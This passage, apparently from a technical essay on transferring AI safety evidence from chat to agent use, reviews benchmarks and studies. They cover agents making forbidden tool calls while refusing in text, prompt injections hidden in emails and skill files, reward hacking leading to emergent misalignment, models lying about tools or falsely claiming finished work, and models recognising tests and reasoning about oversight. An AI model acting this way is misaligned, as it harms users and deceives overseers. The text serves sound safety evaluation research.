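The GAP benchmark covers more capable models but measures something different. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six models in simulated workplaces, such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm, and analysed 17,420 runs. They looked for runs in which the model refused a request in its final text after attempting a forbidden tool call, a combination they call GAP. The table covers the 13,533 runs with harmful requests.

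| Model | Forbidden call: neutral prompt | Forbidden call: safety reminders | Forbidden call: tool use encouraged | GAP: neutral prompt | GAP: safety reminders | GAP: tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
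| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Every run in the GAP benchmark gave the model tools, so there was no chat condition. The runs differed in the system prompt, the wording and the enforcement of rules, although Gupta and colleagues describe GAP as posing each request once in chat and once with tools. GAP therefore compares what a model says with what it does in agent use, and doesn't measure the difference between chat and agent use.

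The GAP rate can be unrelated to how much a model's behaviour differs between chat and tool use. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in chat but carries out every one without objection when it has tools. Its behaviour could hardly differ more between the settings, yet its GAP rate is zero because it never refuses while acting. A model that behaved identically in both settings could still have a high GAP rate if it tended to write out a forbidden command and then decline to help.

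GAP is more useful as a warning that monitors can't always rely on text refusals. When GPT-5.2's system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of the runs with a text refusal also contained a forbidden call, compared with 1% for Claude with safety reminders. A monitor that treated every text refusal as safe would have missed about a third of the GPT-5.2 runs with a forbidden call.

Some of these cases may be less alarming than they look. The benchmark scores text only at the end of a run, so a model that queried a database, saw sensitive records and then refused to reveal them counts as a GAP case. The query itself may still be a violation, but the model didn't hand over the records.

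The rates of forbidden calls also depend heavily on how often a model uses tools at all. With a neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, the models differed much less, with only 11% to 24% of runs free of forbidden calls. These last percentages are low partly because most of the simulated workplaces counted any call to a data-access tool as forbidden.

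DeepSeek's results show that an average can mislead. Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools reduced its rate of forbidden calls from 79% to 50%, apparently because it used tools less. It made an average of 1.8 tool calls per run, down from 3.4, and Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain the drop. Among runs with at least one call, the forbidden-call rate fell by only about eight percentage points.

The benchmark also compared runs in which software blocked forbidden calls with runs in which it let them through. The rate at which models attempted these calls differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. Blocking reduced how much private data reached the final answer. This fits a causal diagram in which controls outside the model affect the harm more than what the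 model tries to do.

The entire experiment cost about $120 in model access fees, so adding a text-only version of each request would be cheap, at least when failures are as common as these.

### Comparing the same outcome

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) scored the text of the final answer in every condition so that the outcomes could be compared. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests, sometimes with a web page on the same subject, and another model rated each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

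| Condition | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.80 |
| Request with the page's text pasted in | 2.47 |
| Model fetches the page with a tool, then answers | 2.66 |
| Model fetches the page after a harmless request, then receives the harmful one | 2.44 |

The share of answers rated 3 or higher rose from 28.7% for the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched the page. Most of the 0.86-point rise in the average rating doesn't require a tool, since 0.67 points appear when someone pastes the page's text into the prompt. The other 0.19 appear when the model fetches the page. The prompts with a page also include an instruction to base the answer on it, so some of the 0.67 may come from the instruction instead of the content.

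The timing of the fetch mattered too. When the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request, the average was about the same as with pasted text. Nawal and colleagues interpret this as a commitment effect: once a model has acted on a harmful request, it becomes less likely to refuse it. An extra harmless exchange before the usual fetch explained only about a third of the reduction. If they are right, the effect would not appear in chats where the user supplies all the material, and it could matter more in tasks with many actions. The experiment has only one fetch, so it can't show whether the effect grows with more actions.

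The subject of the page made the largest difference. Pages unrelated to the request gave an average score of 1.72, slightly below the request alone. Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour raised the score to 2.25 when they were relevant to the request. This suggests labelling chats that contain relevant pasted documents, because they resemble this part of agent use more closely than other chats do. Reweighting can then adjust for this difference in inputs, which may account for much of the apparent effect of tools.

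The size of the effect still varied widely. Fetching a page raised the average by 0.29 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. Effects were much smaller on several closed models, which developers offer only as a service. Pages opposed to the harmful behaviour raised the score by 0.07 points for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet scored 1.00, the lowest possible, on the request alone.

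### Earlier results from browser agents

Some earlier evidence on the difference between chat and action comes from agents that operate a web browser. Cartagena and Teixeira describe an experiment by Kumar and others in which an agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the prompts, although the same model refused those requests in chat. Because the prompts were reworded, we again can't attribute the whole difference to the browser.

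Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEARENA*, tested agents on 250 harmful tasks on copies of realistic websites, including a forum and an online shop. GPT-4o attempted 68.7% of the tasks, including the 34.7% it completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 36.0%. These results are direct evidence that agents often complied, but the study had no chat condition, so they don't show how much more often agents complied than in chat.

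*SAFEARENA* also corrects for the agent's ability. It pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, such as posting a different message on the same forum. Its normalized safety score is the share of pairs in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, counting only pairs in which it completed the harmless one. Without such a correction, an agent can look safe because it can't navigate the website. If a more capable model replaces it, the share of harmful tasks completed may then rise, even if the new model is no more likely to attempt them.

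### When training changes chat more than agent use

Training could cause a model to behave differently in chat and agent use. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards good text, so its effects may not fully carry over to the choice of tool calls. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment observed only behaviour.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and others, 2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts. The models learned to reward hack on coding tasks, meaning they earned the reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. These models also misbehaved in unrelated situations, a pattern called emergent misalignment. After safety training on chat-style prompts, their behaviour was aligned in chat-like tests but remained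 misaligned on agentic tasks.

If that result is general, it undermines the use of chat records, because the developer would have trained the model on situations like those in the record, and the record would show the training at its most effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails 1,000 times per 100,000 tasks in both settings. Training on chat prompts reduces this to 50 in chat and 500 in agent use, a tenfold gap. If the developer then adds agent tasks to the training and the agent rate also falls to 50, the gap disappears. The chat rate is 50 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the chat record whether the agent rate is 500 or 50.

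Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing reward hacking, diverse safety training, and inoculation prompting, which changes how the training prompts present the hacks. Diverse safety training is a plausible remedy if a model behaves differently in chat and agent use because it was trained on too narrow a range of situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the related claim that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it.

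Attempts to reproduce the underlying misalignment have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models. They told some models about three possible hacks in the prompt and taught others about them beforehand through roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. Many of the models learned to hack reliably, but misalignment was inconsistent.

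The table gives their misalignment rates on three of the tests. The Olmo models learned from documents and the GPT-OSS model from prompts.

| Trained model | Standard misalignment questions | Monitor Disruption test | Frame Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |
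| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |

All five had similar results on the standard questions, from 1.3% to 3.5%, but their results on the other tests varied widely. Nobody could have predicted from the standard questions alone which model would do badly on which test. The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in random seed, yet their Frame Colleague rates were 65% and 39%. Some of this misalignment may not come from reward hacking, because the comparison version of Olmo 7B, trained with no hacks available, also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

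Yudelson and Ivanov found even less. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of hackable coding tasks, without documents or prompts describing the hacks. Both models became frequent reward hackers, but their misalignment rates on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the Monitor Disruption test, as it had before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents used in other studies may have primed models to connect hacking with a malicious character, but note that their own training may have been too weak.

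Reward hacking was much more common on software tasks, which made up almost all of the training, than on other tasks. This is a conditional shift within agent use, so even results from auditing agents on one kind of work may not hold for another.

Neither replication tests the claim that matters most for chat records, which is that chat-style safety training fixes misalignment in chat but leaves it unchanged in agent use. Both measure misalignment after the model learns to hack, without a later round of that training. They do make it less certain that ordinary reward hacking produces broad misalignment.

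### Evidence for small gaps

Some models behave much more consistently than the headline figures indicate. Gemma's $\Delta$ with safety reminders was 3%, close to the rate at which the scoring rules flagged benign requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call in 5% of runs with safety reminders and triggered no false alarms in 648 harmless control runs. The 5% rate is due in large part to the model's reluctance to use tools, but reluctance can be a reasonable response to a harmful request.

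Safety reminders reduced the problem in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested and all six that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. The gap is therefore partly under the operator's control. A developer can choose the system prompt, test the agent with it and make it part of the safety claim, but the claim then no longer applies if a customer replaces the prompt.

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Plaut (2026) as evidence that safety training based on preferred and rejected responses survives later training for helpfulness, although helpfulness fell steadily as safety increased. This evidence counts against the idea that any further training erases a model's caution, but it doesn't show that caution carries over from chat to tool use.

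In their own tests, Wei and colleagues hid malicious instructions in emails, web pages and skill files (working instructions that an agent treats as trusted), then gave agents ordinary office tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40% of the attacks overall, but none that required it to forward credentials or take a destructive action. GPT-5.1 carried out 60% to 63% of the attacks that required those actions.

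The running example counts those actions as the most serious, so the zero is encouraging, but the sample is small. The benchmark has 120 test cases and five types of harmful action. If the cases were evenly divided among the types, about 48 would involve credentials or destruction, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. That is about thirty times the chat failure rate of 200 per 100,000 for credential tasks.

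### Whether the gap can serve as a correction factor

A developer could multiply chat failure rates by a fixed number to get agent failure rates only if the ratio between the two were roughly constant across models, system prompts and tasks.

Gupta and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much it varies between models. Dividing the rate of unsafe calls by the rate of non-refusals in chat gives these ratios:

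| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 0.47 |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 0.34 |

The ratios compare different events, so their absolute values mean little, but the variation between models is informative. The largest ratio is more than six times the smallest, although all five models received the same prompts and tools. If we applied this range only to the example's credential tasks, the agent's overall failure rate would be anywhere from about 27 to 139 per 100,000. A developer who needed a rate below 100 per 100,000 could pass or fail depending on which model's ratio was used for the correction.

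The five ratios also give an estimate of $\tau$, the between-setting spread in the hierarchical model. Their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.76. A difference between two settings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, so the estimate of $\tau$ is about 0.5. At that value, the million chat tasks are worth about two observed agent failures. With only five models, $\tau$ could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5. This evidence is weak, but it counts against a value as low as 0.1, as do the crash rates of driverless cars.

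A ratio from these experiments also may not apply to rare failures. Qwen's unsafe rate as an agent was 2.2 times its rate in chat, but its odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were 3.6 times as high. For a chat failure rate of 200 per 100,000, multiplying the rate by 2.2 gives 440 per 100,000 for the agent, while multiplying the odds by 3.6 gives about 720. The experiment can't show which is right, because it tested requests that models often fail, and the developer cares about tasks that models almost always get right.

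"With tools" covers several conditions, because a model can run in different agent frameworks, the software that connects it to its tools and manages its steps. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three of them. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time overall in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Chance could explain these overall differences, since each would have a standard error of about six points even with 120 independent cases per framework. The pattern by type of attack also changed. Email attacks succeeded 45% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot, while skill-file attacks succeeded slightly less often in Nanobot than in OpenClaw.

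The available evidence therefore doesn't support a general correction factor. A developer could still measure the gap for one model with a fixed system prompt and framework, using tasks like those the agent will receive. The developer should keep the wording the same, repeat each version and use one definition to count both proposals and actions. They should also record how often the model uses tools, so that a later increase doesn't surprise them.

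Such an experiment needs many runs when failures are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 200 to 400 failures per 100,000 credential tasks, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 12,000 tasks with tools and 12,000 without, assuming the runs were independent. Smaller experiments can still reveal very large gaps and inform the prior for the difference between the settings.

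## Predictions checked against what happened in the target setting

Besides running matched-prompt experiments, an analyst can forecast results in the target setting, collect data there and check the forecast against them. Psychologists' repeated experiments allow this on a large scale, and OpenAI has done it for several releases of its chat models.

### The same experiments at 65 sites

Jin and colleagues took their 680 studies from two projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, which together tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Laboratories volunteered for Many Labs 1. The organiser of the Pipeline project invited laboratories whose participants should, in theory, show the original effect, so we expect its sites to differ less than those in Many Labs 1.

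For each pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, Jin and colleagues treated one as the source and the other as the target. They used all the source's data, but from the target they used only participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then calculated a 95% prediction interval for the target's result and checked whether the actual result fell inside it.

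Some of the intervals assumed that the sites did not differ. Others assumed covariate shift and corrected for it, either with a doubly robust estimator or with weights that made the source's participants resemble the target's on average. In both projects, both kinds of interval contained the target's result less than 95% of the time. The corrected intervals sometimes did worse than the uncorrected ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The correction also didn't reliably bring the estimate closer to the target's result.

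Earlier research supports this. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. They also cite a study in which the corrected estimates were right on average across many sites, but note that such estimates can still be far off at individual sites. Being right on average would therefore be of little help to a developer releasing a single agent.

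### Using the visible shift to bound the hidden one

An analyst can measure covariate shift before collecting any outcomes from the target. Jin and colleagues asked whether its size also indicates the size of the conditional shift, which the analyst can't see. To compare the two, they put both on a standardised scale. For a failure rate, the measures are

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_T[X_\ell]-\mathbb{E}_S[X_\ell]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_S(X_\ell)}}, \qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_T\big[Y-r_S(X)\big]}{\mathrm{sd}_S\big(Y-r_S(X)\big)}.$$

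The covariate measure $t_X$ is the typical difference between the settings across $L$ covariates, in standard deviations. Correlated covariates need a transformation first. The measure $t_{Y\mid X}$ is the conditional part of the two-part identity divided by the standard deviation of outcomes around the rates the covariates predict.

For most pairs of sites, the conditional measure was no larger than the covariate measure. This suggests a simple interval of the reweighted estimate plus or minus $t_X\,\mathrm{sd}_S(Y-r_S(X))$. Such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. With results from the same sites on other hypotheses, Jin and colleagues could estimate the usual ratio of the two shifts and narrow the intervals further.

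They explain the pattern with a model in which the population undergoes many small random changes. These changes affect recorded and unrecorded features about equally. Outcomes also vary for reasons the changes don't affect, such as who happens to receive the treatment, so the standardised conditional shift tends to be smaller than the standardised covariate shift.

The explanation doesn't cover deliberate changes. Jin and colleagues give the examples of researchers recruiting only students at one site and only middle-aged people at another, or altering the experimental materials. They tested one dataset in which researchers had deliberately chosen 13 varied groups of participants, and the bound still held for most pairs, though it was looser than necessary. They suggest that researchers who want variety mostly vary what they can observe, which makes the observed shift larger than the unobserved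 one.

Giving a model tools is closer to changing an experiment's materials than to recruiting different participants. Jin and colleagues say their analysis may not apply to changes in materials, and Yu's experiment with and without tools shows how it could fail. The prompts were identical in both conditions, so the measured covariate shift was zero and the bound would have allowed no conditional shift, yet violations rose sharply. Treating tool access as another covariate wouldn't help, because it never varies in text-only chat, so its variance there is zero and $t_X$ is infinite.

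Even if the pattern did hold, it would barely narrow the range of possible rates for rare failures. In the running example, the differences in task mix give a $t_X$ of about 1.66, and the standard deviation of outcomes around the predicted rates is about 990 per 100,000. The conditional shift could then be as large as 1,640 per 100,000, so the agent's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1,710 per 100,000. As with the bound on missing variables, unexplained variation makes the interval very wide.

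### OpenAI's forecasts for new chat models

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with an old model, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that automatic graders flag for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders measure the rate in real conversations with the new model.

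The new model writes the replies, so the method does not have to assume that the old and new models behave alike. It still assumes that people will bring similar conversations to the new model and that the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the model will run.

The main test covered GPT-5.4 and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, extremism, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as lying about tools, inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished work. One of the nine covers the model talking about being in a test. The conversations came from ChatGPT users and excluded business accounts, OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. Both the source and the target were therefore mostly ordinary chat.

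The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. Afterwards the team corrected two mistakes in the comparison forecasts, both of which had favoured the simulation.

The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

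| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall more than sixfold, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

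Williams and colleagues also looked at earlier releases retrospectively. Across 60 combinations of category and release, 40 of them retrospective, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. However, a high correlation is easy to achieve when some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both, but the largest error was 21-fold for the simulation and about fivefold for the repeated rates.

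The registered test also failed to show that the simulation was better than repeating the old rates. It scored each forecast by how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66). The result depended on a few categories. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

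Simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the rate does not change.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in harmful content, while the existing tests got 7 right. The simulation's predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were also more accurate than rates derived from those tests in 6 of 9 categories. The p-value for that comparison was 0.047, but they don't treat it as confirmation because they corrected the comparison forecasts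 after seeing the outcomes.

The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 also provides a benchmark for $\tau$, the between-setting spread. The two models' log rates in the same product differ by about 0.76 (root mean square), which corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5. Some of that difference is chance, because some categories contained only a few cases, but it is still another reason to doubt a $\tau$ as low as 0.1 for chat and agent use.

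#### Searching for new kinds of failure

Graders can count only the failures that someone has defined, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated audit that searches conversations for new types of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they show in retrospect that an audit of the simulated conversations would have found it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

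For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The reported conclusion is that no new type occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, assuming that at most ten new types existed and that the audit notices any type that appears at least ten times. If the audit could be trusted to notice a single case, the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.4 per 100,000 for any one type. Finding nothing in an imperfect search is therefore much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of conversations.

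### Where the forecast errors came from

The forecasts could go wrong because people brought different conversations to the new model or because the simulation differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations as well as on the old ones. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on conversations from GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its simulated rate on its own conversations, and $R(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

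$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{R(5.4)} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{different conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{R(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect simulation}}.$$

The two errors can partly cancel. If the old conversations doubled a forecast and the simulation cut it to a quarter, the final forecast would be half what it should be.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, and the forecast for calculator hacking would have been at least 14 per 100,000 instead of 1.7. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the real product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

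The conversation factor corresponds to the task-mix part of the two-part identity, since the model and the simulation stay the same and only the conversations change. The openings also contain the old model's replies, so this factor includes more than a change in what users ask. The simulation factor compares a real deployment with an imperfect copy of it, so it does not correspond to the conditional part, even though in both the conversations stay the same and the failure rate differs. A better simulator can remove the difference between the deployment and its copy, but not a real change in how a model behaves when it has tools.

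Using different conversations caused only modest errors, but this doesn't show that conditional shift is small between chat and agent use. Both sets of conversations came from the same chat product, and the new model wrote the simulated replies and then ran in a similar setting. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal a change in mechanism between settings.

Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week within one model's deployment. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent releases, although the biggest changes came between releases. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so users' conversations may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations as the source. If an agent's failure rate varied as much, a rate measured in one pilot week could soon be out of date.

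### Replacing private conversations with public ones

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. The new models wrote a final reply to 100,000 of these chats. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

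*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a larger version of this test with five models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to the old chats, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote those chats. Having a new model reply to old conversations can therefore reveal new failures that an analyst would miss by only reweighting the old model's graded replies.

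The predictions were worst for the six categories of behaviour that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work and promising to work in the background. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. Even if the other two had no error, the six could average only about 4.5-fold. The direction of the difference is more believable than its size, because a separate score that allows for chance in rare events was also significantly worse for the six.

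About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Such short conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, so the test shows only that old chats predict agent-like failures badly within chat. It doesn't measure how well they would predict an agent's failures.

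Public chats may be better at ranking models than at predicting their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating risky test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether the WildChat results reflect a general tendency that extends to serious risks or whether Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models because it is one itself. A ranking alone can't support a safety claim, because the safest of the 11 models could still fail too often.

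### How much prompts change between users

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) also uses WildChat, and appears to show that small changes in prompts greatly reduce performance. It reports a "73% average loss" from moderate shifts. Its framework, LENS, covers 192 combinations of training and test data that differ by period, type of user or location.

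For each combination, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one model on prompts from the source, such as chats from Tokyo, and another on prompts from the target, such as chats from California. Both models then answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the source-trained model lost, and 73% appears to be its average. In one example, a model trained on earlier months lost 53% of comparisons, tied 15% and won about 30%. A judge may prefer one answer to another even when both are good, so a 73% loss rate doesn't mean that performance fell by 73%, and the difference in quality may be small.

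The comparison also differs from the one a safety analyst needs. It tests two differently trained models on the same prompts, whereas a developer who applies chat evidence to agents has one model and two sets of tasks. It measures which answers a judge prefers, not how often anything unsafe happens. The fine-tuned models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

LENS is more informative about the prompts themselves. Seegmiller and Preum measured similarity with MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text and falls towards zero as they diverge. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and only 0.05 between prompts from different places. Importance weights depend on an estimate of the agent's future tasks, and if its first users all work for one company in California, their tasks may be a poor guide to those of later customers elsewhere.

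### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model may recognise a direct agent test and behave differently, a problem that real chat records don't share. Williams and colleagues measured this problem with GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read complete runs from several sources and judged whether each run came from an evaluation or real use. A monitor also looked for metagaming, meaning reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring the model.

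| Source of the runs | Judged to be an evaluation | Contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

The copies found the simulated conversations nearly as hard to recognise as the real ones, but they recognised almost every traditional test. They seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

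A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 27% of the scheming runs, 1.2% of the reward-hacking runs, none of the SWE-Bench runs and 0.018% of real conversations. Monitor models also read the reasoning and rated how much metagaming had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50 for scheming tests, 73 for reward-hacking tests, 9 for SWE-Bench and below 0.1 for real conversations. These ratings are based on the model's reasoning, so they don't establish that it would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected a test.

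A developer can make tests harder to recognise by starting them from real records, but the comparison above used chat records to simulate chat. Equally natural agent tests would need realistic files, tools and tool outputs as well as realistic requests.

### Simulating a coding agent

Williams and colleagues tried to build such tests from about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. Agent runs are hard to repeat because each step depends on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. They therefore used another language model to simulate the output of each tool call.

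To make these outputs realistic, the team gave the tool simulator four aids: the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4, acting as judge, the real and simulated versions of a final turn and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the test covers only differences that GPT-5.4 can detect, and the team had improved both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds.

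When GPT-5.4 ran in this simulated environment, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real runs. OpenAI describes the simulated rates as just about within the error bars. This match tests the simulator rather than a forecast, because both sets of runs used the same model and tasks. The team then simulated GPT-5.5 and predicted that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare those predictions with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

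The study suggests that old agent runs can help predict a new agent's behaviour, but it offers little support for predicting it from chats. GPT-5.4 already had the same kinds of tools and tasks, so there was overlap from the start. Three of the four aids came from records of agent work, which a developer with only a chat product wouldn't have. Even with those records, the original run becomes less useful when the new model takes a different path, because the simulator then has to invent more of the results.

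For rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose that future versions could sample more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. They add that even this would not be enough if new abilities created risks that old conversations don't bring out, and they don't claim that their forecasts would hold after a step-change in a model's abilities.

None of these tests forecast an agent's failure rates from chat records and then compared the forecast with the agent's real use. A developer with records of both chat and agent use could do this in retrospect. OpenAI, for instance, had about 700,000 chat conversations and 120,000 internal agent runs for GPT-5.4. The analysts would choose one definition of failure, measure failures per task in both sets of records, and make their forecast from the chats before anyone graded the agent runs. Repeating this for several models would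 show how widely the ratio of agent to chat failure rates varies between models.

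## How far earlier evidence can reduce direct agent testing

The forecasts above stayed within chat or within agent use, so a developer who releases an agent still needs some direct agent tests. By the rule of three, a developer with no other evidence needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Engineers who assess automated vehicles, nuclear plants and railways have long asked how far a good record elsewhere can reduce the number of tests needed.

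### The least favourable prior

Power priors need a discount and hierarchical models need a spread between settings, and neither can be estimated from only two settings. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires the analyst to state only a few beliefs about the failure rate. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable posterior that any of those priors produces.

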